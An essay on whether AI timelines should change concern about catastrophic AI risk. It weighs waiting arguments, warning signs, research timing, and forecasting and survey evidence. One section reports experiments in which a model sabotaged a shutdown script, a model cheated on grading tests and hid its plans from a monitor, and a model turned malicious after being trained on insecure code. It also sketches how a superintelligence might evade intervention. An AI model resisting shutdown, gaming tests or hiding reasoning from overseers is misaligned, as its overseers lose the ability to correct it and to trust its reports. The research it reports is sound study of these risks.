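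The EU's AI law gives some support to people who would rather wait, because it shows that an early draft can miss the technology it is supposed to govern. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models. Fortune (2023) reported that they approved their version in June 2023, more than two years after the proposal. But negotiations were already under way when ChatGPT appeared, and starting from nothing would probably have taken longer.

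If a treaty on dangerous AI took 15 years, there would be a 7.5 percent chance, on B's forecast, that the AI would arrive first. A, who expects dangerous AI much sooner, would put the chance at over 50 percent. Slow projects such as treaties therefore make most sense to people with long timelines. Someone who agrees with A has more reason to look for measures that take a year or two.

### The case for waiting

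LeCun's comparison of AI with turbojets is about method as well as timing. Fortune quotes him as saying that engineers eventually made turbojets "incredibly reliable and safe", though nobody could have explained in 1930 how they would do it. In a version quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he says AI will become safe as cars and planes did, through repeated refinement. He adds that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity. He also told TIME that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, while designing a reliable one takes expertise.

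The history of jets supports much of this. Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet in January 1930, but the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, didn't enter service until 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water, pressurised it repeatedly, and found that the metal failed from fatigue. Nobody could have run that test in 1930. But general research on metal fatigue had begun in the nineteenth century, when railway axles kept breaking, so the investigators knew what to look for.

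Engineers could learn from the Comet crashes because they were still alive to redesign the plane. LeCun openly assumes that mistakes with AI will also be survivable, which his opponents dispute. He gave his reasons in a 2016 post quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016), where he wrote that an AI takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes and no regard for safety, and that any such risk was at least a few decades away. But if he is wrong that mistakes will be survivable, repeated refinement can't be the whole method, because the first serious failure might leave no one able to correct it.

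The economist Robin Hanson made a more general case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. He agreed that AI will eventually deserve a lot of effort, but argued that people will know more about the problem later and that resources they save now will still be available, so anyone who wants to spend them early needs a special reason. He compared early work on AI to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He said it would be crazy to build a research field if nobody will need it for ten or a thousand times as long as it takes to build.

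Hanson thinks useful safety analysis usually starts from a concrete design. The designers of a nuclear plant study accidents that never happen by going through the plans and asking what follows if this pipe bursts or that strut breaks. Most technologies also fail on a small scale first. A car crash kills a few people in one place, so engineers could wait for real crashes before working out how to prevent them.

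Hanson allows for an exception. If AI might appear suddenly, at an unpredictable time, and nobody could influence it afterwards, people would have to prepare beforehand. He thinks this depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, it has a half percent chance of arriving next year, and Hanson agrees that this would be a reason to act. If it depends on many small improvements, it might take 180 years or 220, and nobody needs to worry about next year. He expects it to depend on many small improvements, because most innovation comes in small steps, as gains in locomotive performance have since about 1800.

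But steady progress can also be fast. Knowing that there is plenty of time requires knowing how far AI still has to go. Hanson relied on experienced AI researchers for this, and in 2019 they were telling people that they weren't close. ChatGPT came out three years after his interview, and Bengio, who is as experienced as any of them, writes that before then most AI researchers, himself included, thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away.

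Hanson's rule about building a field also gives a less clear answer than his example of nuclear weapons suggests. Suppose it takes 20 years to train researchers and find out which questions matter. The wait from the year 1000 to the first nuclear weapons was nearly fifty times that long. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which is at least five times as long as building the field would take. For someone who expects dangerous AI in 40 years, the wait is only twice as long.

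Robin Hanson accepts some early work. He said that some people should always be asking whether the time has come, and that 10 to 100 people thinking abstractly about what might go wrong would probably be enough. He objected more to so many people who care about the future focusing mainly on AI. By 2022, according to *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he had concluded that their fears were much more about change in general than about AI in particular.

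Hanson's worry about false alarms is harder to answer. Enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that the time has come to colonise space, and he thinks people will find it hard to believe them when it has. If the public is told repeatedly that dangerous AI is about to arrive, and it doesn't, people may have stopped listening by the time it does. This is a good reason not to rest the case for concern about AI on short timelines. Someone who has said only that there is a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and a larger chance later, will have less to retract if dangerous AI hasn't arrived by 2046.

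### Warning signs

Waiting is safe only if people will recognise the moment to stop. Oren Etzioni suggested how they might in a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, which *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* reproduces with objections. He proposed four "canaries", after the birds that coal miners carried to warn them of bad air:

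- AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a person does who decides to learn to drive, notices trouble with parking and practises it
- cars that drive themselves as well as people drive
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors
- AI that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

To show how far away the last of these was, Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. He wrote that if any of the canaries collapsed, people would have "ample time" to design robust off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.

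Etzioni gave no reason to expect ample time, and he had introduced the canaries as signs that superintelligence was "around the corner". The reply points out that preparing might take many years and that some of it should be done before the signs appear. Published as Covid-19 was spreading, it adds that by Etzioni's reasoning, governments should fund disease control only once a local outbreak has started to spread. In Etzioni's favour, *New article from Oren Etzioni* notes that people will have to solve limited versions of AI safety before they can put self-driving cars and AI doctors into general use. Those solutions may not work for AGI.

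Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, had already argued that no sign would settle whether AGI was near. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he described a 1960s experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everybody leave without looking foolish. He expected nothing similar for AGI, because after each advance people could say it was still far away. He also wrote that key technologies have often seemed decades away five years before they arrived.

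*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a technology can seem decades away shortly before it arrives. A commenter on MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite problem, having been ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive. Both are right about some cases, which suggests that people can badly misjudge how close a technology is in either direction. This is a problem for anyone who plans to wait until AGI feels close.

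What happened to Etzioni's fourth canary fits Yudkowsky's prediction quite well. The question about the trophy is a Winograd schema, a puzzle in which the reader must work out what "it" refers to. According to a later review co-written by organisers of a contest based on the puzzles, specially trained systems had passed 90 percent by 2019, the year before Etzioni's article. People score about 92 percent. Since late 2022 anyone with a phone has been able to have a long conversation with an AI about almost anything. This alarmed some researchers, as the 2023 statement on extinction shows, while others said that the systems didn't really understand what they were saying. Nobody announced that Etzioni's warning sign had appeared and that it was time to build the off-switches.

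Choosing both the warning signs and the response in advance would help. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for choosing the signs using expert judgment. Hanson also thought it might be time to set up a tracking system. It could include experts' lists of problems that AI still can't solve, and data he had studied on how automated about 800 kinds of American job are. But job data would be a late sign of some dangers, because an attacker can misuse a new capability long before employers adopt it.

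Other sceptics think there will be many chances to stop a dangerous AI even if people miss the early signs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it runs on, automated the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and failed to switch it off. People could prevent the catastrophe by intervening at any of these checkpoints. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an imagined doomsday computer, "don't build one", applies to the first checkpoint.

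Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, manipulate people and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This follows fairly easily from their definition of superintelligence, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that such a machine is possible. Their objection to the first checkpoint is better because it is about how people behave. To refuse to build a dangerous AI, developers have to recognise that it is dangerous, and new abilities have often surprised the people who trained the models. Competitors have to refuse as well, but no AI company paused the training of its largest models when an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause.

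Another problem with the argument is that people may not be able to use an opportunity when they have it. Governments could have acted on the ozone layer in any year from 1974, but took 13 years to sign a treaty with binding limits on the chemicals that damage it. An opportunity that lasts six months is of little use if people need ten years to act. The checkpoints are therefore a reason to prepare early, so that people can use them.

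### Research that could and could not start early

Critics of early AI safety research expect it to look quaint once advanced AI exists, much as a 1945 attempt to prevent computer hacking would look today. The best advice in 1945 might have been to keep the punch cards in a locked box.

Some early arguments about AI risk have held up better than others. As Swoboda and colleagues recount, by 2008 researchers were arguing that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources. Others had pointed out that a machine that learns from rewards may find a way to get the reward without doing the job. These arguments assumed very little about how the machine would be built, and they came years before present systems existed.

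Experiments in 2025 found some of this behaviour in language models. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a script would shut them down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged the script, in a few cases even when told to allow the shutdown. Palisade suspected that training had rewarded o3 for finishing tasks more than for following instructions, so the sabotage needn't mean that it wanted to survive. Either way, off-switches turned out to be less reliable than Etzioni had implied.

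Researchers at OpenAI reported the same year that a model in training had learned to cheat on the tests that graded its code. It often stated its plan in the reasoning it wrote before answering, and a weaker model that read this reasoning caught most of the cheating. But when the researchers penalised the model for stating such plans, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A theorist in 2005 could have predicted the cheating, but could not have invented this method of detecting it, or discovered how the method fails, without a machine that reasons in readable English.

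In another 2025 study, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and were surprised to find that it also began to give malicious advice and say that AI should enslave humans. Nobody had derived that result from first principles. So LeCun and Hanson were largely right that the detailed work needed real systems, but wrong if they meant that nobody could have identified the problems in advance.

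People with long timelines can usefully work on general questions, such as how to state a goal so that a capable machine can't satisfy it disastrously. These questions are more likely to stay relevant than work on the details of today's models, which may not carry over to the AI of 2070. That AI might not produce any readable reasoning at all. Experiments are also limited in what they can show. A weak AI may behave well only because it couldn't succeed at misbehaving, so its good behaviour tells us little about a more powerful one. Somebody has to think about that difference beforehand, because by the time an experiment could reveal it, it might be too late to respond.

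### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay by Toby Ord, considers which work is best done early. Ord called the main reason for delay "nearsightedness". People decades away from a problem can't see its details, so more of their work will turn out to be irrelevant. But he thought this matters less for work that gives later efforts a better start. A field's direction is easier to change while the field is small, and someone who learns a skill or recruits colleagues early benefits for longer. Some research has to be done in sequence because each step depends on the one before, so hiring a thousand people in the last year can't replace twenty years of it. Ord concluded that the following decade should go mostly to setting direction, building skills and growing the field, with more of the detailed research on particular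 risks coming later.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that when the timing of risks is uncertain, people should, other things equal, favour work on those that might come early. If dangerous AI comes soon, only the people working now will have had a chance to help. If it comes later, more people will probably have joined them, and extra work does less good the more others have already done.

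A small example shows how this works. Suppose forecaster B can assign 200 years of research. Some of it can go to preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years, and the rest to preparing for AI that arrives later this century. Without B's help, other people will have done 100 years of useful research by an early arrival and 900 by a late one. Suppose also that each doubling of the total does the same amount of good, so the benefit grows with its logarithm. If x is the number of research years that B assigns to early arrival, B should choose x to maximise

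0.1 × ln(100 + x) + 0.7 × ln(1,100 − x)

where 0.1 and 0.7 are the chances of early and late arrival. The first year of research is worth 0.1/100, or 0.0010, if B assigns it to early arrival, and 0.7/900, or about 0.0008, if B assigns it to late arrival. So B should begin with early arrival even though late arrival is seven times as likely. The two values become equal when x is 50, and B should assign the other 150 years to late arrival.

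| Chance of early arrival | Chance of late arrival | Early work that also helps later | Years for early arrival | Years for late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (B) | 70% | none | 50 | 150 |
| 5% | 75% | none | 0 | 200 |
| 70% (A) | 25% | none | 200 | 0 |
| 10% (B) | 70% | half | about 188 | about 12 |

The dates make a big difference to what people should work on. Lowering the chance of early arrival from 10 to 5 percent moves all the effort to late arrival. Whether work on early arrival stays useful later matters just as much. If half of it does, as in the last row, B should work almost entirely on early arrival, because that work helps in both cases.

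The example assumes that B's researchers would be equally effective whenever the AI came, which is doubtful. People in AI safety who know the leading companies well may have more influence if AI arrives soon, before governments and rivals take over the field. A foundation with billions of dollars may have more influence if AI arrives later, because it would struggle to spend the money well in two years, but over 15 it could train researchers, start organisations and perhaps pay for AI systems to do safety research. So two people with the same timeline might reasonably prepare for different dates.

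The value of preventing an AI takeover may also depend on when AGI arrives. Prevention does less good if a dictator then uses the AI to rule forever. Suppose a world that gets AGI in 2035 has had more time to guard against this than one that gets it in 2027, and that its future is worth 40 percent more on average if no takeover happens. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 is then worth as much as reducing it by 1.4 points in 2027. Nobody can estimate this difference in value precisely, but ignoring it amounts to assuming it is zero.

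### The cost to present problems

Even useful early work has a cost if it draws attention and money away from people whom AI is harming now. Mitchell told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that putting all the focus on existential threats takes it away "from things that are really important right now". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from several critics, without attributing the whole of it to her or anyone else. They give it two premises:

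1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does today.

Their evaluation is mostly negative. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of extinction do. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates about their products too, usually by playing down the dangers. And in 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, then vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite evidence that public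 interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.)

These examples count against the idea that talk of extinction has crowded out other concerns about AI, but interest in AI ethics might have grown even more without it. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

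Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the effect on public opinion directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance to avoid choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then rated how worried they were about various risks.

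The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, they were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms.

The survey is weaker evidence about money and political time. A participant can call both problems serious without giving anything up, whereas a legislature can pass only so many laws in a year and a foundation has a limited budget. Reading a few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Bengio answers the distraction argument by observing that people rarely ask others to stop talking about climate change for the sake of children in forced labour. That is a fair reply to demands to stop discussing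 AI catastrophe, but funders still have to decide how to divide their money between the two problems.

The objection that early work diverts resources from AI's present harms is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. If 100 researchers, the largest group that Hanson thought necessary, each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $30 million a year, or about 0.1% of the investment in generative AI in 2023. Spending that much is unlikely to leave much less for work on bias or disinformation. The objection is stronger against a 15-year treaty negotiation, which would occupy many of the same diplomats and officials who could be dealing with present harms. It is stronger still against a long pause in development, which would also delay whatever good the technology might do.

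## Whether people's concern follows their timelines

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both became publicly alarmed about advanced AI in 2023, soon after deciding that it would arrive much earlier than they had thought. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about its dangers, and told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Two days later he wrote on social media that he now predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence".

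In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio answers an imagined sceptic who thinks it a waste of time to try to prevent unknown risks, since nobody could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio replies that he used to think exactly like this, but that ChatGPT and GPT-4 reduced his estimate of the time until superhuman AI "from 20 to 100 years to 5 to 20 years". By his own account, then, he once accepted something close to the near-date argument and became concerned when his timeline shortened.

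The change in Bengio's dates greatly raises the near-term risk but barely changes the total. He calls his newer range a 95 percent confidence interval. If the older range was one too, and superhuman AI was as likely to arrive before each range as after it, his probability of its arriving within 20 years rose from 2.5 to 97.5 percent. If superhuman AI carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the risk over 20 years would rise from 0.25 to 9.75 percent, while the risk over 100 years would rise only from 9.75 to about 10 percent.

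But the reasons Hinton and Bengio now give for concern would also have applied under their old timelines. In the same post, Hinton wrote that "nobody really knows", and that this "is why we should worry now". The timing was also uncertain when he expected a wait of 30 to 50 years. Bengio's argument about how slowly governments act was already a good one when he thought superhuman AI might be only 20 years away. So their timelines help explain when Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, but their reasons for alarm don't depend on short timelines.

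They had also changed their minds about how powerful AI could become. Bengio cites Hinton's point that computers can divide up their learning and exchange trillions of parameters, while people can share only a few bits per second through language. Someone who comes to think that AI is both nearer and more powerful has two reasons to worry more, and may not know which one increased their concern.

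Bengio's new range is also surprisingly narrow. It leaves only a 2.5 percent chance that superhuman AI will take more than 20 years, although he writes in the same document that it could take decades. Such a narrow range is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty he appeals to elsewhere.

### A tournament and a follow-up

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has evidence from two projects on whether concern generally follows timelines. This is better evidence than the examples of two well-known people, which can't establish a general pattern.

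In a 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months predicting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median expert on AI put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI or a comparable economic transformation would come by 2070, their estimate rose to at least 1.5 percent. The assumed date clearly mattered to them, but their new estimate was still only about half the experts' original one, and the experts would presumably have raised theirs too under the same assumption.

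The superforecasters had short or long timelines depending on the event, so it is less clear which timeline to compare with their concern. They gave "advanced AI" a 50 percent chance of existing by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13 percent chance that by 2070 AI could fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. They gave less than a 4 percent chance that global economic growth would exceed 15 percent in any year by then.

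The institute then brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were all experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

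The two groups hardly persuaded each other. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The definition covered only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people remained or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. An AI taking permanent control of a large and prosperous human population would not count, although it would be an existential catastrophe by the definitions of Bostrom and Ord.

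The two groups agreed almost exactly about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The sceptics saw a 90 percent chance, and the worried group an 88 percent chance, of AI that outperforms people cognitively in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. They may have disagreed about the decade, but a belief that such AI was more than a century away can't explain the sceptics' calm.

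The two groups disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". Sceptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time, robots to lag behind software, and businesses to take years to adopt what researchers had built. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI this century but not use it widely, compared with 4 percent in the worried group.

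This supports Cotra's view that the dispute is more about when AI transforms the physical world than about when AGI arrives. But it doesn't fully explain why the sceptics expect such a long gap between powerful AI and displacement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists this among the questions that need more research.

### How far the gap narrows over a thousand years

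One of the sceptics told the researchers that his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought it would take longer to build the AI, then time for it to become misaligned, and then a long time for it to kill everybody, so the whole process would be too slow to finish by 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested how common this attitude was by asking about longer periods. They also asked about a wider range of disasters, which included the death of half the population and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. These are the medians:

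| Outcome and period | Sceptics | Worried group | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 points |
| Any disaster on the wider list by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any disaster on the wider list within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) sums this up by noting that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. The longer period only partly explains why the groups look so much closer. Including less extreme disasters shrinks the ratio between their estimates by a factor of 36, and extending the period shrinks it by a further factor of 3.5. The sceptics thought a miserable future much more likely than extinction. They put the chance of a severe fall in well-being by 2100 due to people misusing AI at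 4 percent, twice the worried group's estimate.

Measured in percentage points, however, the wider list makes the disagreement larger, and only the longer period makes it smaller. So the period does matter on either measure. The worried group put nearly all its risk before 2100, with just 3 percent for the following century and 1 percent for the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 12 percent for 2100 to 2200 and 20 percent for the rest. (Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole, and the sceptics' come to about 40 percent rather than 30.)

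If the groups disagreed only about dates, they would agree about the risk of extinction over a long enough period. We can't tell whether they do from the figures for the wider list of outcomes, because two people who both expect a 30 percent chance of disaster may have different disasters in mind, such as extinction and widespread unhappiness. The sceptics also placed roughly 20 percentage points of risk before 2200, about 250 years before their median date for AI to displace humans. They evidently thought AI could do great harm without taking over, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people could misuse AI before it transforms the economy.

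Many of the sceptics still saw themselves as concerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance. People can evidently worry about a risk they think is small or centuries away.

### What a correlation can show

In these two groups, late dates and low estimates of risk by 2100 clearly go together, but there are at least four possible reasons.

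Part of the link between timelines and concern comes from asking about catastrophe by a fixed date. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2450 has to give a low probability of catastrophe by 2100, however likely they think it is later. Such questions will therefore produce a correlation even among people who agree on how likely catastrophe is once AI becomes dangerous.

The researchers recruited people because they disagreed about risk, which exaggerates any difference that usually goes with that disagreement. With 11 people on each side, one or two unusual recruits could change that side's median a lot.

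A more general outlook could also produce both beliefs. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived. Someone who expects slow change will probably predict both a late takeover and a low chance of extinction, without deriving either from the other.

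Concern may also influence timelines. Someone who becomes frightened of AI may read more forecasts by other frightened people and adopt their dates. The difference in reasoning styles might also result from the disagreement rather than cause it. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that sceptics can just point out that nothing like this has ever happened, whereas people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will come, which takes more steps.

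*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of conversations about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral claims. It traces their dispute over existential risk mainly to different beliefs about causes. Some speakers think engineers can design a complex system to behave as intended, while others expect it to develop behaviour nobody planned. LeCun and Bengio fit this description well, since they gave similar dates yet disagreed about catastrophe. But guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of either side.

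Asking the same person how a particular event would change their estimate is more informative. Rosenberg and colleagues did this for dozens of events that might happen by 2030. The table gives participants' median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, before and after they assume that the event has happened.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.05% |
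| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | Sceptics | 0.1% | 1% |
| An AI, acting on its own, influences the result of an election | Sceptics | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year or more | Worried group | 25% | 40% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | Worried group | 25% | 6% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | Worried group | 25% | 2% |

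A collapse in investment would halve the sceptics' estimate of the risk, presumably because it would delay powerful AI beyond 2100. Evidence of dangerous behaviour would raise it at least tenfold. The worried group's estimates depended most on alignment and on the opinions of people they trusted. A solution to alignment would cut their estimates by more than 90%, even if AI arrived when they expected, but it wouldn't change the sceptics' median estimate.

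Expecting very rapid economic growth wouldn't make everyone more worried about catastrophe. The worried group put the chance of at least one year of global growth above 15 percent by 2070 at 43 percent, and the sceptics put it at 2 percent. Every sceptic's estimate was lower than every worried participant's. Yet when participants assumed that such growth would happen, ten of the 22 thought catastrophe more likely, four saw no difference, and eight thought it less likely, including six of the 11 worried participants. Some participants reasoned that an economy could grow that fast only if people had powerful AI reasonably well under control.

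The release of GPT-4 also affected people in opposite ways. It shortened Bengio's timeline and helped to alarm him. But of the six worried participants who lowered their risk estimates during the project, three said they did so because politicians and the public paid more attention to the danger after GPT-4 came out. For those three, this attention outweighed any effect the release had on their timelines.

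### Surveys of researchers and the public

AI Impacts has surveyed far more people about both dates and risks. Its 2023 survey, covered in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, included 2,778 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent in both years.

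That figure didn't rise when the expected date moved 13 years closer in one year, though it should have if concern simply followed timelines. However, AI Impacts told respondents to assume such machines would exist at some point, so they were estimating a conditional risk. By the formula given earlier, that risk should stay the same when the expected date moves, unless the date affects how well people prepare. The result suggests that the typical researcher didn't think losing 13 years of preparation made AI much more dangerous. We can't tell from it whether the researchers who gave the earliest dates were also the most worried, and a median can stay the same even when answers at the extremes change a lot.

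*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports, from a nationally representative survey, that Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021 and increasingly expected sentient AI to arrive soon. ChatGPT came out between those dates and could have caused both changes by itself.

The public's timelines were already very short in 2023. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median American that year expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Yet Hoes and Gilardi's American and British participants were much more worried about the harm AI does now, which suggests that short timelines alone don't make people put extinction first. However, the survey respondents may not have meant what experts mean by these terms. The survey didn't define them, and people who expect AGI three years before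 human-level AI are clearly using "AGI" differently.

### Experiments that change the date

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving people different dates at random. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this with 2,440 American adults. Some read nothing about timelines, and the rest read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), people who read about earlier dates were generally no more concerned about losing jobs to AI than those who read about later dates. They were also no keener on retraining schemes, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

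When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were more concerned than the people who had read none, but they didn't support different policies. So hearing that AI would take jobs worried people somewhat, while hearing that it would happen in 2026 rather than 2060 added little or nothing. (The university's own news story, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, says that the shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, so any effect was small.)

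This is the most direct evidence available, but it has two serious limits. One is that Menon and Zhang asked about jobs. A person might not worry about unemployment in 2060 because they will have retired by then, but that reason doesn't apply to the extinction of their grandchildren.

The other limit is that the participants may not have believed the forecasts they read. The news story also says that the forecasts didn't meaningfully change people's views of when job losses would occur. If someone reads "2026" but still expects 2045, their answers don't tell us how they would feel if they expected 2026. The experiment is therefore good evidence that announcing an early date does little to change people's opinions, but weaker evidence that their opinions would stay the same if they believed it.

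Menon and Zhang note that research on other risks has also often found that making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it. Climate change is the best-studied example. An international team led by the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu tried 11 ways of influencing people's views on climate change, with about 59,000 participants in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it more than any other method did, but only by 2.3 percent. Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6 percent, when people wrote a letter to someone in a future generation.

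None of these effects was large, and "closer" in such studies usually means closer in place and personal experience as well as in time. But the letter result should interest anyone campaigning about AI, because the letter directs people's attention to someone who will live decades from now, and it worked at least as well as making the danger seem closer.

### When AI seemed to slow down

Events in late 2025 roughly tested whether people worried about AI would worry less if it seemed further away. Disappointment over GPT-5 had led Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, to treat the worried camp as refuted. Sacks said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". For *MIT Technology Review*, Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it, giving them a chance to respond.

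Most of the people interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* said their timelines had become slightly longer over the previous year. They were somewhat relieved, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time". But they were still committed to their cause. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that forecasts of AGI had fallen from many decades to between a few years and 20. She said that if AGI were possible even within the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on the problem.

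These interviews are consistent with Russell's claim that the case for concern doesn't depend on short timelines, but they are a weak test of it. Lovely chose people who were prominent because they were worried, so someone who had stopped worrying would probably not have been on his list. The interviewees' timelines had also moved only slightly, and a change from an expected 8 years to 10 is little reason to worry less. A better test would be to interview people whose expected date had moved from 2035 to 2090. Even Toner's remark doesn't show what she would think after a change that large.

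Sacks and Krishnan had a fair point about how the case reached the public. Hinton and Bengio had both cited shorter timelines to explain their alarm, and Daniel Kokotajlo's best-known forecast was titled *AI 2027*. A newspaper reader could reasonably conclude that the danger depended on the date. People will suspect advocates of changing the argument if they cite the date when it helps their case but otherwise say it never mattered.

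But the officials' conclusion didn't follow, and Kokotajlo called their posts "deranged and/or dishonest". A disappointing product in August 2025 could not refute a forecast about 2027, let alone one of 5 to 20 years. Slower progress was at most evidence that powerful AI would arrive later. To treat it as evidence that AI was safe, Sacks and Krishnan needed to argue that the danger depended on an early arrival, and they didn't.

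### When extinction seemed close

Less than a year later, the public argument had reversed. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

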